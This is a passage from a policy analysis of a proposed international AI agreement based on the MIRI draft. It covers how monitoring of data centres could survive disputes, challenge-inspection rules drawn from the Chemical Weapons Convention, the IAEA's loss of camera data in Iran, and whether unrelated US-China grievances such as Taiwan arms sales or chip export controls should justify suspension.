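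Governments often withdraw inspectors' access early in a dispute, as Russia did with New START, and a clause forbidding this might only turn a suspension into a violation. A government at war will not let officials of a hostile state inspect its data centres, even if a treaty requires it. A rule that keeps monitoring running during disputes is therefore worth having only if a gap in monitoring is very dangerous and a government in a dispute would tolerate some form of monitoring.

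### How much a site could train unobserved

The length of a training run is the total number of operations divided by the speed of all the chips together:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)

A training run at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.2 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents (10^24 FLOP ÷ (10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second) ≈ 101,000 seconds).

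This calculation seems to assume that every chip always works at its rated speed, which no real run achieves because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Scher and colleagues reach the same figures by assuming 8-bit training at 50 percent utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. The figures match because an H100's rated speed is for 16-bit numbers, and the chip works about twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers.

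A developer training with 16-bit numbers would run below its chips' full speed. Meta reported using roughly 40 percent of its H100s' 16-bit speed for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. At that rate, a run takes about two and a half times as long as it would at full speed.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP at the draft's speed | Time at 40 percent of 16-bit speed | Runs of that size in 90 days |
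|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 7 hours | About 770, or 310 at the slower speed |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 2.9 days | About 77, or 31 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | 29 days | About 8, or 3 |
| 100 | 117 days | 292 days | None |

Even at the slower speed, 10,000 chips would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 unmonitored days, roughly thirty times the ceiling and eight times what it took to train DeepSeek-R1. A state that wanted a powerful model would be more likely to use those days for one large run than for dozens of small ones.

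The same formula gives the largest site that could not finish a prohibited run before one of the draft's deadlines passed.

| Deadline in the MIRI draft | Largest safe site at the draft's speed | Largest safe site at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours to open a site to a challenge inspection | 11,700 H100-equivalents | 29,300 |
| 5 days to explain a suspected violation | 2,340 | 5,850 |
| 90 days between register updates | 130 | 325 |

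These deadlines can also run one after another. A government that waits five days for an explanation and then up to 24 hours for an inspection can wait six days in total, long enough for 10,000 chips to finish two runs even at the slower speed. Scher and colleagues took the explanation procedure from the treaty banning chemical weapons and halved its ten-day limit because software moves quickly, but they say five days may still be too long.

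The deadlines matter less in normal times, because inspectors and sensors watch declared sites continuously. If a party suspends that monitoring, the others have only these slower procedures. Under the draft's lower ceiling for further training of an existing model, a site with 100,000 chips could in principle finish a prohibited run in 17 minutes at the draft's speed, or 42 minutes at the slower speed. Start-up time and the losses from linking so many chips would lengthen the run, but no council could meet in time. Safeguards that prevent a prohibited run at the largest sites therefore have to be in place before the dispute begins.

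### Who can stop an inspection

The draft's challenge inspections are meant for cases of suspicion, and a party shutting out monitors would be an obvious case. But Article X requires the Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus. If China suspended monitoring and the United States asked to inspect a Chinese site, China could vote no. The inspected party must also approve the inspectors, so China could reject the team as well. The founders, which have most of the world's AI chips, could use both powers, while parties without a council seat, such as Brazil or France, could only reject the inspectors.

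The model clause takes away a suspending party's vote. In a council of only the United States and China, the United States would decide alone on inspections of China if China suspended, and China would be unlikely to sign an agreement with that clause.

In an earlier version of the draft, *Article III* on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the council 15 members. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten are elected. A simple majority approves a challenge inspection, so a suspending great power could lose the vote. It would need allies to block an inspection, though six members could also do so by staying away, since two-thirds of the council must be present. Scher and colleagues preferred a small council because the United States and China have most of the influence over AI and because a few members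 can act faster. That argument is reasonable for routine business, but it fails when the United States or China is the suspect.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, an inspection requested by one state of another goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The requesting state sends its request to the council and the head of the inspectorate at the same time. The head of the inspectorate checks that the request is in order, chooses the team, and notifies the suspected state at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. The council's deliberations may not delay these steps. The council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three-quarters of all its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state may vote.

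Stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters majority on the council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), or 31 of its 41 members. Other matters of substance need only two-thirds, and the members mostly work by consensus, according to OPCW's *Executive Council*. The negotiators wrote the special rule for inspections because these are what a guilty state would most want to block. Great powers have no guaranteed seats on the council. In 2023 OPCW members voted Russia off it for the first time, which FDD (2024), a Washington think tank, credits to rules that let large majorities overcome obstruction.

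The chemical rule needs changes before an AI agreement could use it. If neither accuser nor accused may vote, a council made up of only the United States and China would have nobody left to block a request, so every request would go ahead. The limit of 20 inspections a year would then be the only protection against harassment. The three-expert panel from the model clause could block a request instead, if all three experts agreed within 12 hours that it was abusive. Each party should also approve a list of inspectors in advance and lose the right to reject them once a request arrives.

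No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, though the agenda in OPCW (2025) still included a report on the staff's readiness to carry one out. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian chemical weapons sites. Paul Walker, an arms control expert, later asked why Washington had not requested an inspection if it knew enough to choose targets, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up his question. Governments may not want to reveal what they know, or may fear that inspectors will find nothing and clear a guilty state.

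Access is also slow, because the convention's annex gives the host up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. In less time than that, 10,000 chips could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling. The AI draft's 24-hour limit is better. An AI agreement could also let governments seek an inspection without making an accusation, by opening any declared site to inspection without further evidence once its monitoring has stopped.

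### Five ways to keep information coming

Notifications could continue during a dispute if they had their own treaty. Russia's suspension of New START left the separate 1988 agreement on launch notices in force. Scher and colleagues expect that governments would divide their draft among several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons. Their staged plan for reaching the full agreement includes yearly confidential statements of the location and size of each side's data centres, and advance notice of major training runs. A short treaty could cover both, with its own withdrawal clause, a fixed message format and officers on duty day and night. Washington and Moscow have had such offices since 1988. There is no technical obstacle in 2026, and the AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September might grow into a similar system. But a hostile host can stop sending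 notices or send false ones, and the other parties would then need different evidence of what it was doing.

The MIRI draft requires its technical body to share everything it learns with the United States and China. A Chinese official deciding whether to leave the cameras on during a crisis over Taiwan would know that Washington would receive every image. A neutral custodian in a third country could instead receive the data, tell the parties only whether the chips had stayed within the limits, and release the rest under rules fixed in advance. The United States and Iran used an intermediary when Iran freed its American hostages in January 1981. Algeria's central bank controlled the escrow account holding the Iranian assets that the United States was returning.

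The legal form is therefore familiar, but no government has set up such a custodian for AI. The custodian would also have to judge from the data whether a site had been training. One method is to rerun a sample of the site's declared work on other computers and compare the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that this needs computers that both sides trust with their secrets, and calls that "a tall order". A hostile host can still cut the connection or refuse entry to the custodian's technicians.

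During a dispute, the host can keep the recordings under the inspectorate's seal and hand them over when the dispute ends. This is the easiest arrangement for an angry government to accept, because no information leaves the country until then. It needs tamper-evident cameras, secure storage and regular visits from technicians, all of which nuclear inspectors already use.

Ordinary cryptography could make tampering with the sealed recordings detectable. A computer can reduce any file to a short code that changes if the file is changed. If the site sent out each day's code, the other parties would learn nothing about the recordings but could later check that nobody had altered them. The host could still destroy the recordings or refuse to release them. Delay is also a problem for AI, because a recording released after three months might show that a dangerous model has existed for most of that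 time. Sealed records mainly deter governments that expect to return to the agreement and face questions.

Cameras running continuously on site can show that no chips have left a building, and power meters can show whether the chips are on. It is much harder to tell from power use alone whether a site is training a model or answering customers' questions when its owner is a state that wants to hide what the site is doing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on more than 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals around the world, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at data centres immediately, but that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research.

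One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising methods limits the connections between chips. A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data, while answering questions takes far less communication. Inspectors could group chips in sets of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each set and slow links between sets. The site could then serve customers efficiently but could not efficiently train a large model. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, plus physical access.

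This works well in a dispute because the slow cables stay in place after inspectors leave. A seal and a camera on the cabling would show whether anyone had replaced the cables. The protection depends on training methods staying roughly as they are, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research into training across scattered chips. A hostile host can switch off the monitoring equipment, remove it or refuse to let technicians service it, but the other parties would notice within minutes if the signal stopped.

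AI chips could need a fresh digital licence every few weeks and stop working without one. Scher and colleagues mention this as an optional barrier to withdrawal, with several parties having to approve each renewal. It would also remove a weakness in their Article VII, which mentions chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely, though China could veto any order to disable its own. Chips whose licences were not renewed would stop without such an order.

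This is the least mature of the five. A chip has to store a secret key so securely that even a state cannot extract it, and today's chips probably do not. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a secure processor to sit beside existing chips in under two years. A year later, Scher and colleagues wrote that they knew of no significant progress and expected robust versions to take another two to five years (late 2027 to late 2030), with weaker ones available sooner.

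A hostile host can refuse to install the locks and keep using chips that never had them. Many governments would also see an off switch under foreign control as a threat. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in chips it sold in China. Nvidia denied building any. If Washington could withhold renewals at will, it would do so in a trade dispute. Renewal should therefore be automatic whenever a site's monitoring data arrives, with no government involved in the decision.

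### The sealed cameras in Iran, 2021 to 2025

The closest thing to a test of monitoring during a suspension took place in Iran. In December 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop the voluntary monitoring measures in the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States had already left. From 23 February 2021, inspectors would lose their wider access to sites and their use of the cameras and meters that only the deal required. The IAEA could still inspect declared nuclear material under Iran's older safeguards agreement, a type of agreement that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of every member without nuclear weapons.

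Two days before the deadline, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, reached a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" in Tehran with the head of Iran's nuclear organisation. He told reporters it would "bridge this period" without the loss of monitoring, according to the UN recording. Under the joint statement on the IAEA site, Iran would fully observe its safeguards agreement, the agency would continue its necessary monitoring for up to three months, and both sides would keep the understanding under review. They listed the monitoring activities in an annex that they never published, the Arms Control Association noted.

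The agency's equipment would keep recording, but Iran would hold the data. Murphy (2021), in *IAEA says talks with Iran continue as monitoring deal set to expire*, reported that the agency called this a black-box-type system and that diplomats said it covered enrichment levels. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Extend Inspections of Nuclear Sites* reported that Iran committed to hand over the data once the United States eased its sanctions. Iran's nuclear organisation said it would otherwise erase the recordings after three months.

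The purpose was to preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets them account for everything made or moved since their last check. If Iran had returned to the deal, the agency could have used the recordings to reconstruct the missing months (IAEA, 2022).

For over a year this partly worked. Iran and the IAEA extended the understanding by a month in May 2021, and the equipment kept running after that without a formal renewal. Iran let technicians service it every three months. But in June 2021 an explosion or attack, which Iran called sabotage, hit a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, damaging some of the agency's equipment and destroying data. Iran admitted new cameras only in December, under an agreement. The IAEA later said it could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

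The arrangement ended over a separate complaint. On 8 June 2022 the agency's board censured Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites. Iran switched off two devices at its Natanz plant that day, and the removal of 27 cameras had begun by the next day (Gambrell, 2022, *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*). One of the devices let inspectors follow enrichment remotely (Los Angeles Times, 2022, *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says*). Inspectors put the cameras and their data from a Tehran research centre and two Esfahan workshops into storage there, under the agency's seal (Murphy, 2022). About 40 other cameras stayed because the older safeguards agreement required them (World Nuclear News, *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*).

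Grossi said that the chance of reconstructing the record was now "very, very small" and would be gone within weeks. The Western governments quoted by The National (2022) worried most about centrifuge production. By 2024 the agency was reporting that it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges and key centrifuge parts Iran had made, and about Iran's heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It said it could not restore that knowledge. In 2023 Iran allowed some cameras back at Esfahan, but the agency did not get to see the footage. Iran never handed over the recordings from 2021 and 2022.

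The agency could still count enriched uranium, because that duty came from the safeguards agreement. In May 2025 it estimated that Iran had 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites the next month, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency altogether, and the inspectors left in early July.

Iran's case supports putting an AI agreement's most important monitoring in a separate, older commitment, because Iran's safeguards agreement outlasted its voluntary measures by over four years. The case also shows that forbidding suspension does not always prevent it. IAEA (2021) records that the safeguards agreement has no mechanism for suspending its detailed arrangements and that Iran could not change them on its own. Iran still stopped applying one of them, the duty to report new nuclear facilities as soon as it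 decided to build them.

Iran bargained with the recordings, promising to hand them over in return for sanctions relief and keeping them when the relief didn't come. If the cameras had sent their data to a custodian abroad, Iran could have stopped the recording but could not have withheld earlier recordings. Iran might have rejected that arrangement in February 2021, when Grossi had two days to find something it would accept. The parties to an AI agreement should therefore choose the custodian when they sign.

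The comparison also fails because inspectors could recover less at a data centre. The IAEA lost track of machines in Iran, but a full search of the country might in principle have found them. Inspectors who return to a data centre can count the chips in a day, but they cannot tell from the chips what was computed six months earlier.

### A duty to keep chips visible or off

A ban on suspending inspections would be too rigid if it required foreign inspectors to stay on site in every crisis. What the other parties need is to know whether the chips are training, and there are several ways to show that, including having the chips off. Two more paragraphs in the model clause could set this out:

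7. No party may suspend the monitoring of a declared site. If monitoring data from a site stops for longer than Annex B allows, the party must switch off the site's AI chips at once, without waiting for any decision, and keep them off until the data resumes. Chips whose connections the inspectorate has limited and sealed may continue to run while the seals remain under observation.
8. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless the panel unanimously finds, within 12 hours of the request, that the request is abusive. A site whose monitoring has stopped is open to such an inspection without further evidence.

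Annex B would list the longest gap in data that the other parties could tolerate at each size of site, as in the last section. The duty to shut down would begin automatically, since either founder could veto a shutdown under the MIRI draft's rule. But a broken cable could then shut down a site that hospitals or banks rely on, so large sites would need several independent sensors to keep one fault from stopping all the data.

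A government could still ignore paragraph 7, but the others would learn within hours that it was running unmonitored chips, and satellites could often show whether a large site had shut down. Iran's partners argued for months about whether its steps had gone too far, and this rule would leave less room for that kind of argument.

### Espionage, leverage and danger

Governments have good reason to suspect inspectors of spying. In 1999 American officials acknowledged to newspapers that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. A data centre may hold military files, customers' records and unreleased models, and in a war its floor plan would help an enemy choose targets.

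The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state protect sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons, and propose other ways of proving its compliance. The MIRI draft similarly allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive facilities. That option should be used during a dispute, since a power reading or an intact seal reveals much less than an inspector would see on site. The rule that all data goes to Washington and Beijing would undo much of this protection, so it should lapse for data from a party in dispute, and the custodian should hold that data instead. Some information will still leak, though the location of a large data centre is already visible from space.

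Monitoring is also one of the few things a wronged state can withhold without physically hurting anyone. If an agreement forbids this, a government facing unfair sanctions may feel it must either accept them or withdraw. This objection is strongest for countries with few chips and no chip industry, which cannot hold back exports as Washington can. They could still skip meetings and stop updating the register, but this would put little pressure on a great power.

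But withholding access hurts countries outside the dispute, and it didn't get Iran what it wanted. The United States did not lift its sanctions in exchange for the recordings. Iran may have gained time and attention, and a government with no better option might think that worthwhile. For AI, the risk to other countries is too great, because a few days without monitoring at a large site could allow a new model that nobody outside the country knows about. Weaker parties need some other remedy, such as a quick ruling from the panel on their complaint.

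Inspectors may also be in physical danger. IAEA staff have been stationed at Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since September 2022, so monitoring in a war zone is possible, but in December 2024 a drone hit one of the agency's vehicles during a staff rotation. An AI agreement should not require anyone to stay in such a place to monitor computers.

The inspectorate should decide when its inspectors leave a site, because a host that could order them out for their own safety would have an easy excuse to end inspections. After they left, the site's sensors could keep monitoring. If the sensors also failed, the chips would have to be switched off under paragraph 7, unless the inspectors had already limited the chips' connections with slow cables and sealed them, and someone could still observe the seals. The inspectorate should install these cables at military sites in peacetime,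 because armies are the least likely to switch off their chips.

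## Should unrelated grievances be barred as grounds for suspension?

The model clause allows suspension only over a serious violation by another party, or over war or a public emergency at home, so it already excludes disputes over tariffs or arms sales. But a government can bring an outside dispute into the agreement in other ways.

### How an outside dispute gets in

A government can suspend cooperation over an unrelated grievance, as China did in 2022 when it broke off climate talks with the United States because an American politician had visited Taiwan. It can also make settling such a grievance a condition of returning, as Russia did when it demanded an end to sanctions before it would resume disposing of plutonium. And it can break an agreement as a countermeasure against a wrong committed outside that agreement.

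A rule that only restricts the grounds for suspension would be easy to get around, because any agreement as detailed as the MIRI draft will produce some real violations that a party could cite. If the United States sold weapons to Taiwan, China could suspend over a late American chip register and then refuse to resume compliance until the sales stopped.

The agreement needs a separate rule on countermeasures. In 2020 a WTO panel found that some American tariffs on Chinese goods broke trade rules. China could point to a ruling like that and stop reporting its training runs until the United States lifted the tariffs. The International Law Commission's rules would not prohibit this, because they protect obligations such as the ban on the use of force and basic human rights from countermeasures, but not arms control obligations.

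An AI agreement should close all of these routes, but it should not stop governments from answering an AI violation with tariffs or sanctions. Scher and colleagues list trade restrictions and visa bans among the steps to try before sabotage or military force. Those measures risk harming trade to protect the limits on AI, but trade would recover more easily than the limits would.

### The subject-matter test

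Arms control treaties already have a phrase that seems to keep unrelated disputes out. New START let a party withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had jeopardised its supreme interests, as quoted in *Implications of the New START Suspension*, a commentary from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention have nearly the same phrase, and Article XV of the MIRI draft copies it.

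The most serious test of the requirement that withdrawal be based on extraordinary events related to a treaty's subject matter came in March 1993, when North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's demands for inspections. Britain, Russia and the United States, which hold the treaty's official documents, publicly questioned whether these events met the requirement. The Security Council noted their statement and asked North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, but it did so after direct talks with the United States, which were probably what it wanted.

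In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at once, since only one day remained on the withdrawal notice it had given in 1993. It blamed American hostility and the IAEA. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, and the chairs of later treaty conferences have kept North Korea's nameplate themselves to avoid deciding.

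Other governments have easily satisfied the phrase. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, it cited the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction, which was plainly related to the treaty's subject. Russia kept American missile defence plans out of its formal case for suspending the CFE Treaty, which has a similar withdrawal clause. So the phrase probably affects which reasons governments give. There is no clear case of it keeping a government in a treaty, though a government that read the clause and quietly decided not to withdraw would leave no record.

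The phrase is weak because the departing state decides whether it applies. New START at least required a withdrawing state to name the events it relied on in its notice. Article XV of the MIRI draft has no such requirement, so a state could withdraw without naming any event.

"Related to" is also too loose for the dispute most likely to matter, which is over Taiwan. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and they want it to accept inspections under a special arrangement, as it does for nuclear material. China could therefore argue that almost anything about Taiwan, including a shipment of American missiles, is related to the subject matter of an AI agreement. That would be a bad argument about missiles, but the wording would not exclude it.

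A treaty's preamble can widen its subject further. Russia used New START's preamble to connect the war in Ukraine to a treaty about nuclear missiles. The preamble to an AI agreement should therefore avoid general language about mutual trust or stable relations.

A loose test does less harm in a withdrawal clause, since no great power would sign a treaty it could never leave. Suspension can have a stricter test because withdrawal remains available. The ground for suspension should be the breach of a particular obligation in the agreement, and the notice should name that obligation.

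### What China stopped, and what came back

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. On 5 August, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) listed eight forms of cooperation with the United States that China was cancelling or suspending.

| What China stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Talks between theatre commanders | First call in September 2024 |
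| Defence policy talks | Held in January 2024 |
| Meetings on safety at sea | Held in April 2024 |
| Taking back illegal immigrants | Large deportation flight in June 2024 |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | No clear public date |
| Work against transnational crime | No clear public date, but Xi praised joint work against online fraud in November 2026, according to Global Times |
| Counternarcotics | Working group met in January 2024 |
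| Climate talks | Presidents agreed in November 2022 to resume |

Climate talks resumed within about three months, while the commanders took just over two years to speak. The two governments had not settled anything about Taiwan in any of these cases. Most of the cooperation resumed after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023, when both wanted calmer relations. That week the United States also lifted trade restrictions it had placed on a Chinese police forensics institute in 2020 over the treatment of Uyghurs. China had complained that the restrictions hindered cooperation on drugs, and lifting them helped restart that work, which China had suspended over Taiwan.

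China next halted arms control talks with the United States. The two governments had held consultations on nuclear weapons in Washington on 6 November 2023. On 17 July 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that it would "hold off" on a second round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages that Washington had approved since the first round, worth just over $1 billion in total. The State Department replied that mixing the two issues undermined strategic stability. China's condition for returning was that the United States "respect China's core interests", which is about as vague as Russia's terms for New START.

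There was no second round before Biden left office in January 2025. Yet in Lima on 16 November 2024 he and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A few days later China's defence minister refused to meet his American counterpart, the first breakdown in military talks for a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). Beijing again blamed arms sales. It seems able to separate issues when it wants something, and often does so at leaders' meetings.

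In 2025 the United States and China used technology as leverage in a tariff dispute. China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons need, and in May the United States cut off sales of chip-design software. Washington restored the software sales after China agreed to speed up rare earth exports. In October China widened its controls, and President Trump threatened to cancel a meeting with Xi. They met anyway on 30 October, and each side postponed some of its new export controls for a year.

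Taiwan came up again in May 2026, when Trump said that arms sales to the island could be "a very good negotiating chip". The same month, the Pentagon paused a $14 billion sale, citing the war with Iran, according to Anadolu's *China reiterates opposition to US arms supplies to Taiwan* (2026). In September, China told Washington that it would cancel Xi's visit if the United States approved new sales first, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). The visit went ahead and produced the AI dialogue and incident channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Approving an arms sale before the visit could therefore have prevented that agreement.

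Almost everything on these lists was a meeting or a form of cooperation, so treaties may be in less danger than this record suggests. China's list of August 2022 left out the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit Chinese sites. Beijing may be less willing to suspend binding multilateral duties in protest than to suspend talks with Washington, though it did stop legal assistance, which the two countries had promised each other in a 2000 agreement.

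The incident channel is more exposed to unrelated grievances, because either government can decline to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the Pentagon. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Requiring both governments to answer would also help keep the channel working.

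### Chip export controls

American limits on chip sales to China are the hardest outside grievance to classify, because they may not be outside the agreement. They began in October 2022 and have tightened and loosened since. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days after the November 2026 limits on remote access, and a trade truce remains in place until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales, Rediff reported. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits would test the improvement in relations.

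China would have a good case that the American export controls fall within the subject of an AI agreement. The MIRI draft regulates the same chips, and Article VI forbids any party to sell or transfer them without the technical body's authorisation. Scher and colleagues cite the controls as a precedent for that article. They also suggest that access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could be an incentive to join. If China accepted a training limit on the understanding that it would get this access and then could not buy the chips, its complaint would be about the bargain itself.

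There is also a good case for calling the controls trade policy. The agreement would limit what people do with chips, and a state can comply with a training limit no matter how few chips it owns. The controls would have existed before the agreement, so China would have signed knowing about them. Washington also bargains over them in trade talks. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds, which is hard to explain if the controls' only purpose was to keep powerful chips out of China.

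The practical argument for excluding unrelated grievances is even stronger. The US Commerce Department changes its chip rules often, sometimes several times a year. If each change could justify a suspension, China would nearly always have grounds for one.

Each government's public position on the chip controls would weaken its own case. In July 2024, at the same press conference where it halted the arms control talks, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of politicising "trade and tech issues". If the controls are a trade issue, China could not easily use them to suspend an AI agreement. The United States calls them national security measures, as it did when China challenged them at the WTO in December 2022, which makes them sound much more like the subject of a security agreement. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued both for keeping the chip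 restrictions and for cooperating with China on the pace of AI, and Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

The agreement can avoid choosing a label by asking whether a particular American act breaks one of its rules.

| What the United States does | Does it break the MIRI draft? | What China should be able to do |
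|---|---|---|
| Refuses to sell chips to Chinese buyers | No, since Article VI restricts sales but does not require any | Nothing under the agreement |
| Stops Chinese firms renting chips in other countries | No, since the draft does not decide who may rent | Nothing under the agreement |
| Blocks a transfer of chipmaking equipment to punish China over trade | Arguably, since Article VI bases approval on the risk of diversion or withdrawal | Ask the expert panel to rule on the reason |
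| Stops sales that it promised in order to get China to sign | Yes, if the promise is in the agreement | Get a quick ruling and withhold something of equal value |

Article VI gives chip sales between parties a "presumption of approval", which guides the technical body's reviews but does not oblige Nvidia to sell. Equipment sales have no such presumption. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw.

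China may find this table unfair because it offers no remedy for the two American measures China resents most. China would have to bargain for chip sales before signing. Washington has a reason to offer some, since stopping sales is one of the better responses to a party that shuts out inspectors, and the United States can only threaten to do that if it is selling China advanced chips.

### Who could judge

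Many governments say that nobody else may judge their security interests. A WTO panel rejected the strongest version of that claim in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, its 2019 ruling on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. From 2016 Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and other countries. It defended the restrictions under Article XXI of GATT, which allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, including an emergency in international relations. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review this defense, and the United States, which was not a party to the dispute, agreed.

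The panel concluded from the structure of the article that the words "which it considers" let a member judge what is necessary, but not whether an emergency exists. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. A member may largely define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them in more detail the less the situation resembles a war. The measure must also have some plausible connection to the emergency. Russia met these tests because its conflict with Ukraine was public knowledge, and it won the case.

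The plausibility test is easy to pass, but a state can fail it. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency after it broke off relations with Qatar in 2017. The panel still found no connection between that emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was stealing a Qatari company's sports coverage.

This reasoning would not apply to the subject-matter phrase in the withdrawal clauses. Article XXI lists situations that a panel can check, whereas "if it decides" leaves the whole test to the withdrawing state, including whether an event is related to the treaty. The model clause is closer to Article XXI because its grounds are facts that the three experts can examine.

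Even then, the test would be too weak for AI. Washington and Beijing are in a state of "heightened tension" much of the time, so nearly any measure would have some plausible connection to it. The panel also took about two years to report after it was created. That delay might be bearable for lorries held at a border, but a large data centre could finish a prohibited training run on the first day. The facts about Ukraine were also public, while a claim that a rival was secretly training a model might rest on intelligence that a government would refuse to show anyone.

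Great powers might also refuse to accept a panel's ruling. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' claim that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States kept the tariffs and appealed to a body that could no longer hear cases because it had blocked the appointment of the body's members. It might ignore an AI panel's ruling in the same way.

The expert panel should therefore ask only whether the violation named in the notice took place and whether the suspension goes further than that violation justifies. A state using a late register as an excuse would fail the second test. The panel should not try to work out a government's real motive, because a state with a valid complaint may also be angry about Taiwan, and nobody can prove which mattered more.

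The present wording of the model clause could also require the panel to rule on who owns Taiwan, a question it could not resolve. The clause allows suspension during armed conflict on a party's "own territory". China considers Taiwan its territory, so it could invoke the clause if fighting broke out there. Changing the wording to "territory that it administers" would avoid this problem, and China could still invoke the clause if the fighting reached the mainland.

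### The case for linkage

Keeping issues apart can also prevent an agreement, as Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued in a 1979 article on issue linkage. Some agreements would benefit the countries as a group but leave one worse off, and governments often find it politically impossible to pay that country in cash. Adding a second issue on which that country gains can take the place of the payment.

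| Agreement | Gain to the United States | Gain to China |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits alone | 6 | −2 |
| Chip sales alone | −3 | 5 |
| Both together | 3 | 3 |

The two agreements could get both signatures only as a package. James Sebenius warns in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding issues can also destroy a possible deal. If the package also had to settle arms sales to Taiwan, on which neither side can give much, each side's gain of 3 might disappear.

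In a 2004 study, Christina Davis examined American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade from 1970 to 1999. She found that governments were more likely to open their markets when the talks formally tied agriculture to other goods, because exporters who stood to gain from the whole package then lobbied against the farmers, who resisted imports. Something similar could happen with AI, since Nvidia has generally favoured some sales to China and might support an agreement that allowed them.

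Linking the agreement to other disputes may help during bargaining but do harm after the agreement takes effect. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that the United States and China have five disputes outside AI, and that each has a one in ten chance every year of becoming serious enough to stop cooperation. If any of them could justify suspending the AI agreement, the chance of getting through a year without grounds for suspension is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. Over five years, it falls to about 7 percent. With only one such dispute, the five-year chance would be 59 percent. Real disputes between these two governments tend to flare up together, which would narrow the gap but not reverse it.

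The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea shows how this can go wrong. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. In late 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, the American-led group that supplied the oil stopped deliveries, which gave North Korea an excuse to end the freeze. It did so in December and expelled the inspectors, and its final withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in January 2003.

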